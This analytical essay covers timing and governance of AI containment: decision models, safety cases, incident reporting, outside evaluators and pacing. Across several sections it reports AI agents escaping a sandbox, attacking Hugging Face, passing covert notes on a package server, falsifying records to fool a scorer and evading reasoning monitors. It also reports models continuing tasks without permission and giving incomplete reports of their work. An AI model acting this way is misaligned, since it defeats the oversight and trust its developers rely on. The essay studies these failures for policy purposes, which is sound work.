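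| Chance that the later safeguard is ready (t) | Loss avoided by waiting only | Loss avoided by doing both | Added by early work | Added by later learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 35 | 27 | 5 |
| 0.375 | 30 | 48.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 75 | 3 | 45 |

The case for early work is therefore strongest for people who expect little time, and it is weak only for those who are nearly sure they will have enough time. If the developer could keep both safeguards running and they failed independently, doing both would avoid 58 instead of 55 at t = 0.5, so early work would be worth slightly more.

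Early work can also raise t. Suppose the dangerous system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the 24 months after the first clear warning. A safeguard that takes 12 months has a 0.5 probability of being ready in time. If the developer has already prepared logs, test environments and trained staff that cut the lead time to six months, t rises to 0.75, and waiting avoids a loss of 60 instead of 40. The preparation protects nobody by itself, but in this example it adds 20, more than the 15 that the early safeguard adds. People who believe that only real feedback can produce good safeguards therefore have as much reason as anyone to fund it.

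The model leaves out a good deal. It treats t as fixed, but if the developer can learn only by building a more capable system, learning brings the danger closer and lowers t. It also treats 0.8 as fixed, although capability may grow eightfold while the developer applies what it has learned. An early safeguard might create false confidence, or it might fail harmlessly and teach the developer something. The costs and the losses may also fall on different people, as when Hugging Face bore part of the cost of OpenAI's feedback. A single loss of 100 can't represent both a leak that engineers repair and a catastrophe after which nobody makes any more choices.

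### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied this last difference, between reversible and irreversible harm, since the 1970s. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development would be permanent and nobody yet knew what the land would be worth if preserved. They found that delay itself has value, which they called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and a chance to learn more.

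Suppose that developing the land earns 10 this year and, with equal probability, either earns 60 or loses 40 next year. Developing now is worth 10 + 30 − 20 = 20 on average. If the planner waits, she will learn which outcome to expect and develop next year only if it is the good one. Waiting is therefore worth half of 60, or 30, so she waits. If she overlooked the fact that she would learn this, she would value waiting at only 10, the average result of developing next year, and would develop now. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, 30 − 10 = 20.

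If developing the land earned 25 this year instead of 10, developing now would be worth 35 and waiting would still be worth 30. So an irreversible action can still be the better choice. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers the benefits to weigh against the costs, not that people should avoid every irreversible action.

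The example depends on the news arriving by itself, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. In dependent learning, people get the information only by doing some of the development, which strengthens the case for starting. The first position in the argument over containment assumes dependent learning. Two recent economic models of AI reach different conclusions largely because they assume different kinds of learning.

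### Slow adoption when time does the teaching

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is larger the more powerful the technology has become. People learn about the danger as time passes without a disaster, and they learn no faster when more sectors use the technology.

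The best policy under these assumptions is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the main example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual output growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

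In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would be larger than what the technology produces. Faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging, and it puts so much of the benefit in the distant future that a short delay loses little of it. When the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. In either case, private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage.

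The same assumptions put a limit on what a short pause can achieve. After n years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls from 20% to

0.2e^(−0.05n) / [0.2e^(−0.05n) + 0.8]

which is 19.2% after one year and 8.4% after twenty. Someone who believed these numbers would want decades of caution and would learn almost nothing from a one-year delay. If the disaster would take only two years to arrive on average, a single quiet year would bring the chance down to about 13%. Amodei's hope for "an extra year or two" therefore depends on researchers learning much faster than people do in this example, because they are actively studying the models and not just waiting.

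Acemoglu and Lensman present the model as a first attempt and warn that its parameter values are very uncertain. They also measure harm as lost output, which suits disinformation or cyberattacks much better than human extinction.

### Faster adoption when use does the teaching

Joshua Gans, an economist in Toronto, changes the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, nobody can discover a harm until people use the technology. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so using AI in half of all possible cases gives a 50% chance.

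For example, say full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, a harm of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, people should adopt if the chance that AI is harmful is below 25%. Now suppose that the chance is 30% but that people can withdraw AI if it goes wrong. Full adoption costs 0.2 on average in the first period. It also reveals the truth, and in the 70% of cases where AI is harmless, people go on to enjoy the second period. That is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so adoption comes out ahead by 0.43. With these numbers it pays up to a 39% chance of harm. (The formula printed in Gans's draft would give 61%, but the draft's own payoffs lead to 39%.)

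If nobody can withdraw AI after adopting it, the prospect of learning should lead optimists to adopt less at first and mild pessimists to start adopting. People who put the chance of harm at 20% would adopt fully if they couldn't learn anything, but should start at about 69% adoption if they can. Those who put it at 26% wouldn't adopt at all without the prospect of learning, but with it should start at about 47%.

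| | How people learn about harm | Whether they can go back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and Fisher | With time, whatever they do | No | Delay has an extra value, which may or may not decide the matter |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | With time, whatever they do | Only in some sectors | Slow adoption that speeds up later |
| Gans | Only through use, and more use teaches more | Yes | Faster adoption |
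| Gans | Only through use, and more use teaches more | No | A partial start for optimists and mild pessimists |

Gans thus disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about facts. He accepts that waiting makes sense when people can find the harm in a laboratory and adoption may be irreversible, and they accept that early adoption might teach people about misuse, though they leave that case to later research.

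Fisher and Hanemann suggested deciding such cases by asking whether development is the only way to get the information and how much development it takes. A company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but a few exploratory wells are enough. Biologists can study a forest to find out whether it contains medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down.

Most questions about containment can be studied without large-scale adoption. Checking a network connection takes no new AI. Finding out what a more capable model does to a sandbox takes the model, but not millions of users. If a small trial reveals most of what there is to learn, Gans's argument supports the trial and gives little reason for large-scale adoption. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly opposes a pause and calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit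 the damage. Misuse by the public comes closest to Gans's assumption.

Gans's more hopeful case also requires that people can undo a mistake. They could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o, but they couldn't undo the copying of data from Hugging Face. Regulators who don't know how developers learn could look for rules that work tolerably well in every case. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that such a rule can be quite simple: a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experimentation.

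### Which work can't wait

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a 2014 essay on when to do work that reduces existential risk. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so people who start early may work on the wrong problem, or on one that better tools would later have made easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

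Other work is more valuable early. Changing direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and the benefits of training or better organisation last longer. Recruiting people who then recruit others can multiply the work done later. Some projects also consist of stages that have to follow each other, so hiring more people won't shorten them much. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy network before it could run the first test there, so anyone who wants a harder test next year needs to start this year.

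Another researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, persuaded Ord of a further reason to do some specific research early. If the danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each hour of their work will have mattered more. Early work is therefore a hedge against that possibility, much as the early safeguard is most valuable when t is low.

Ord's original timeline is now outdated. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he inferred that most of the risk was about 25 years or more away. A shorter interval weakens the argument from nearsightedness, because researchers can now study many of the failures directly, but it strengthens the arguments about training and about stages that can't overlap. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord now argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for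 a wide range of dates, with a portfolio of work that covers that range.

Nearsightedness is a much stronger argument against containment work that depends on the details of a future model, such as a detector for one predicted form of deception, than against general tools such as logs.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask a similar question about society as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can't be left until then, even though much better AI might help solve them, because the problems arise early, the chance to deal with them closes, early choices set precedents or solutions take time to work.

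One of their examples is the rules and technical standards for AI agents. The internet still depends on protocols and laws from its early days, and people have given very little thought to how to trace an agent's actions to its user, or who should pay for the harm it does. In July 2026, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. Many organisations would need time to agree on a tracing standard, and it would be easier to do so before billions of agents are running without one.

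MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to help countries reach agreements that they couldn't reach otherwise, so waiting has advantages for some problems. But an AI that helps design its own containment is only useful if people can trust its advice, and they want containment partly because they aren't sure they can trust the AI.

### When AI speeds up AI research

All the calculations above take D as given, but Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down is that D may be shrinking. He wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thinks this process, which he calls recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked.

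Some evidence supports his view. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate this, so the trend is more informative than the exact share. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

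The evidence against a large effect so far is at least as good. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the OpenAI system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, found that the best score on its capability index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in data up to 1 September 2026. A dramatic acceleration that summer should eventually show up in the index, but it might not have done so yet, since a developer can use a model internally for months before outsiders can measure it.

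Partial automation has a limited effect as long as people still do the rest. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and the other 74% took as long as before, each generation would take 74% as long, and a doubling time of four months would fall to about three. Even that reduction would make capability grow roughly 17-fold in a year instead of eightfold. In practice the effect may be smaller, because experiments also need computing power, which automating research doesn't supply. The four-month estimate already includes whatever help developers were getting from AI when the measurements were made, so only additional help would shorten it.

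AI can also shorten the lead time, as it did when Hugging Face's analysts investigated the July attack and when OpenAI's agents searched its research environments for flaws. Growth during the lead time depends only on L/D, so if AI halved both, a developer would be no worse off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes a slow spread of AI through the economy to regulation, liability and the difficulty of reorganising firms. A slow spread wouldn't change L/D much, because the research and the first tests happen inside the laboratories.

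The two numbers probably won't fall together, though. AI can write a monitor in an afternoon, but it can't make a rare failure happen sooner in ordinary use or agree on behalf of a company's managers to stop a profitable run. Faster programming also wouldn't have helped OpenAI's staff understand sooner what the agents' message board meant.

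## Rules for acting before the evidence is complete

In May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging notes on a package server and had to judge how much the notes mattered. Governments have to make similar judgements about AI as a whole, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

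Collingridge worried about losing the power to change a technology. Under the evidence dilemma, a bad rule may be hard to change too. Suppose a government had passed a law in 2024 that required thorough tests just before public release. Companies would have hired staff and written procedures for those tests, but the law would have missed research models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Any later attempt to move the tests to an earlier stage would have met resistance from people who had just learned to comply.

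How much evidence is enough depends on what a government wants to do with it. Let p be the probability of a failure, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss that a precaution would prevent, and C the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth taking if

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose the failure would cause a loss of 100 units. Tamper-proof logs that require giving up 0.1 units and prevent a tenth of the loss are worth having once the chance of failure exceeds 1%. A pause that requires giving up 5 units and prevents half the loss is worthwhile above a 10% chance, and a halt that requires giving up 40 units and prevents 80% of the loss is worthwhile above 50%. With these invented numbers, someone who puts the chance of failure at 5% can consistently demand the logs and oppose the halt.

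### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should follow scientific understanding rather than hype, and should speed up the production of evidence. In a report for California's governor the same year, Bommasani and his co-authors counted simulations, adversarial tests and experience from other industries as evidence, alongside observed harm. Under this standard, credible analysis of a risk can justify action before any harm has been observed.

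Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against a high standard of evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but they think that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because familiar, easily measured harms produce evidence sooner than others. They also note that calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They conclude that a government's first aim should be to learn about the risks, and they list 15 goals to help with this, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A government could then require a company to hand over information without first showing that the company was dangerous.

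The two groups' positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both want policy to produce evidence. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group for the report by Bengio and colleagues. The main difference is that Bommasani's group worries more about rules that rest on hype, while Casper's worries more about companies that benefit from an unsettled debate.

Both groups can cite events from 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks before the government let it restore access. Outsiders couldn't easily judge whether such measures were justified, which is a good reason to ask for published evidence. On the other hand, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating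 tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that OpenAI's agents had breached a health statistics website.

Casper's group makes the stronger argument about containment. Independent scientists can study a chatbot's answers from outside, but they can study a company's sandbox only if the company gives them access or a law requires it to. A government that waited for their evidence before acting could wait indefinitely.

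A restriction can also give a developer time to gather evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller ones to assess the model's behaviour and check the safeguards, Help Net Security reported.

### What happens when the evidence doesn't come

Developers and governments have tried four kinds of rule for acting under this uncertainty. The table compares what happens under each when evidence of danger or safety is late, ambiguous or absent.

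| Rule | Late evidence | Ambiguous evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | The safeguard is late too | The developer decides whether the condition has been met | Work continues |
| Safety case | Work waits | Reviewers decide whether the argument is good enough | Work stops |
| Incident reports and outside evaluators | Other developers learn late | Outsiders may challenge the developer's reading | Outsiders may learn that something is missing, but can't act on it |
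| Pacing | More time remains to use it | Researchers have time to gather more | The danger arrives later, but no better understood |

### If-then commitments

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces these commitments to a proposal METR made in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, because a sceptic expects never to have to act on the commitment.

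OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In the 2025 version, long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards were only "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing tests. The Hugging Face attack depended on cyber skills, but also on persistence and attempts to get round controls, and the framework had no thresholds for those.

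The condition can also be met too late. On 7 August, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. Agents running on other models had entered Hugging Face 27 days earlier. OpenAI did act on the possibility, by extending its stricter monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out is a sensible fix, because otherwise failing to detect a danger has the same effect as showing there is none.

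Ambiguous evidence led to a dispute in November over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research in its own rules. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a separate analysis of where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate's range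 is too wide to settle much, and the company interpreting it is also the one that would face the consequences of crossing the threshold.

Better tests won't necessarily remove such ambiguity. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was the first model OpenAI offered to the public after finding that it met the High threshold for self-improvement. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that this model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI therefore had less reason to trust its test results, even though the model's capabilities made clear results more important.

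A company can also withdraw its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that overall risk won't rise much, and remain more protective than the rival.

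Such exceptions are defensible because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But they also allow the developer to weaken the rule when it is hardest to keep.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer lacks evidence, it has no case and shouldn't proceed.

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 applies this idea to reinforcement learning, before release is considered. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what such a case should contain. The developer would check its training data for tasks that reward cheating, and would penalise models that hack their test environments. It would measure evaluation awareness and set levels at which training must stop. It would also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and use live monitoring that could pause a run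 automatically. The proposal doesn't cover internal or public deployment. But in November, OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

These cases can't yet match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, which OpenAI attributes to the complex new behaviour that emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer can use decades of records on metal fatigue, and a new wing is usually much like the old one. A case for the next AI model has to rely on evidence from weaker models, and whether that evidence carries over is disputed. OpenAI's partial answer is to have saved versions of the model attack the sandbox during training, after a separate check that this is safe, so that the tester becomes more capable along with the system the sandbox has to contain.

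Writing the argument down also exposes unchecked assumptions. Suppose isolation fails against 5% of serious escape attempts, and the stopping system fails 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, 0.5% of attempts succeed. But the skill that gets a model out of the sandbox may also help it defeat the stopping system. If the stopping system fails in 60% of the cases where isolation has failed, 3% of attempts succeed, six times as many. A developer that claims the lower figure should have to justify the assumption that the failures are independent.

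In the September escape, for example, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic kill switch failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Tom's Hardware. A safety case that assumed any detected escape would be stopped would have been wrong. A reviewer might have found the fault by asking to see the latest test of the switch.

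Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers OpenAI's list far better than current practice but doubts it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a developer whose case works through a list of known risks can answer every item and still miss a danger nobody listed. He wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. He would also extend the power to veto a run beyond the three people OpenAI names, who are the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist.

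In aviation, an outside authority decides whether an aircraft may fly, but OpenAI writes its own safety cases, and its leaders approve them with oversight from a board committee. So a lack of evidence will stop a training run only if people inside the company are willing to say no to their colleagues.

### Incident reports

If a developer keeps its failures private, the rest of the industry has to repeat them to learn the same lessons. Laws now require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code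 sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Most of the incidents covered by California's law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, and whether falsifying records to fool an automated scorer qualifies is open to dispute. The notes that agents left on the package server in May would almost certainly not have qualified, though other developers who knew about them could have checked their own servers two months before the attack.

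Companies' compliance plans may leave further gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which maps the company's practices to the California and EU laws, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when models circumvent oversight.

American federal agencies have published a broader definition, but only as voluntary guidance. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices from 16 October. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's term for AI under an executive order mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. They ask developers to share both incidents and near-misses with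 the government. They also suggest planting decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed, and checking monitors and shutdown mechanisms before restarting anything. Under this definition, the May notes would probably have counted at least as a near-miss.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can flag a case for publication under OpenAI's disclosure framework, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. One of the first six reports described models using a software repository as a message board. OpenAI cautioned that such reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. Readers can learn what went wrong, but without the number of runs they can't tell whether it happens once in a hundred runs or once in ten million.

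### Outside evaluators

Even an honest company can report only what it notices. Outside evaluators might notice more, and they have less reason to play down what they find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

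Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

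Readers may still not see the evidence behind an outside assessment, as a separate METR project shows. For its study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which could redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a serious reason, because the missing details could add to the danger under study. METR could at least state its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material, though readers have to trust METR for the rest.

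OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms.

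Apollo's terms include a useful provision for missing evidence. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers then know that evidence is missing, though not what the employee said. None of these evaluators can stop a training run, so somebody else has to act on what they find.

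### Pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of capability so that people have time to use feedback. Employees of several leading AI companies called for it in an open letter in July 2026. According to Fortune, the letter said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. It didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, though some signatories wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

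Amodei proposed three steps in September, though he doesn't insist on their order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals didn't. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Outsiders would confirm that companies had taken enough time to align and safeguard their models.

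On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

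The decision shows that test results can stop a release at a company under heavy commercial pressure. But it was a fairly easy case, since Mowshowitz reports that Altman described it as a normal product decision, because users wouldn't have liked the model. We don't yet know what OpenAI would do if its safety staff feared a model that customers loved. The company also planned to keep training from the same base model, so the decision delayed a product more than it slowed the growth of capability.

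On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on AI capability that developers would agree not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say where the limit should be or when it should start. If researchers never reached the milestone, developers would never cross the limit, so a lack of evidence would hold them back, as it does under a safety case.

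Pachocki suggests setting the limit partly by perplexity. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's measurements on a fixed sample of its own code, in logarithmic form, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants to combine perplexity with other measures because it has weaknesses as a shared rule. Companies use different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and training after the initial stage can make a model more capable without changing the score measured at that stage.

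Companies may soon face harder decisions than the one over GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, says staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep some future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

### Competition and China

The most common objection to pacing is that a company that slows down alone will lose to one that doesn't. Safeguards also add to a company's costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security.

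Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each gain 3 a month if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. A conditional promise can change this. Lawfare quotes a leading company that expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If everyone makes that promise and can check that the others keep it, the choice is between all going slowly and gaining 3 each, or all racing and gaining 1.

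The value of such a promise depends on how quickly others would catch a cheat. In this example, a secret racer gains an extra 1 each month until it is discovered, then loses 2 a month because everybody races. If others catch it after one month, two weeks of open racing cancel its gain. If they catch it after a year, cancelling the gain takes six months, and by then its lead may be permanent. This is why Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step for verification, even though they don't slow anything down themselves.

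Competition law is another obstacle, since competitors that agree to hold back products may look like a cartel. Lawfare argues that even uncertainty about the law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could offer clearer protection. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support.

China poses the same problem, but there is no common government to enforce an agreement. Amodei thinks developers in democratic countries could slow down together without giving up America's lead. But the size of the lead limits how much time they can gain. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead would be gone after 18 months. The Americans would have spent those 18 months making nine months' progress, so they would have gained nine months. They would gain the same amount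 by stopping completely, because the lead would then run out in nine months. On these assumptions, the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for requires a lead of a year or two, or Chinese cooperation. The Americans could gain more time if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because the Chinese would then slow down as well.

### The cost of delay

Slower progress would also delay AI's benefits. This concern is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

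Suppose AI's benefits are worth 100 if all goes well, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys them. Their expected value is 90. If a year's delay reduces the benefits by 2%, it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk below about 8.2%. That may be achievable, but the average doesn't show who is harmed by the delay. A patient who dies during that year gets nothing from a cure that arrives after it, even if everyone else is safer. The losses are smaller if developers slow only the training of more capable models, since hospitals and laboratories can keep using existing ones.

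### Who sets the standards

Companies still write most of the rules that bind them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes his argument that specific rules and new laws aren't enough without a change in culture. Mowshowitz agrees that people determined to game a rule will usually manage it.

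One argument for company standards is that developers understand their systems best and can change a rule within days of a failure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for early 2027. Shared standards would make it harder for one company to quietly weaken its own, but the industry would still set them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, also relies on self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

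The companies themselves say they want more than this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Amodei set out Anthropic's policy framework, which would require every frontier developer to engage a qualified independent evaluator. Trump opposes broad restrictions, but the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections have made a law more likely.

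### What the time would be for

In 2023, Amodei asked what to do with the extra time a pause would provide, and that question now applies to his own proposal. He lists work to do, from sandboxing to interpretability, but the list alone doesn't show when the work is finished. A milestone of the kind Pachocki proposes would, if developers could agree on one. He suggests, for example, that researchers might first have to find an alternative to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

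There is also some doubt about whether anyone is slowing down. While Amodei was calling for slower progress, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company improving at that rate would have to slow down by about half just to return to its 2025 pace. The finding doesn't show that Amodei failed to act on his call, because he made it partway through the period METR studied and Anthropic has since delayed some training.

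OpenAI's seven weeks between shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra are a small test of what a delay can achieve. The company spent part of that time cutting its training environments off from the internet, and Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents the whole delay as a way to establish stronger safeguards. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.
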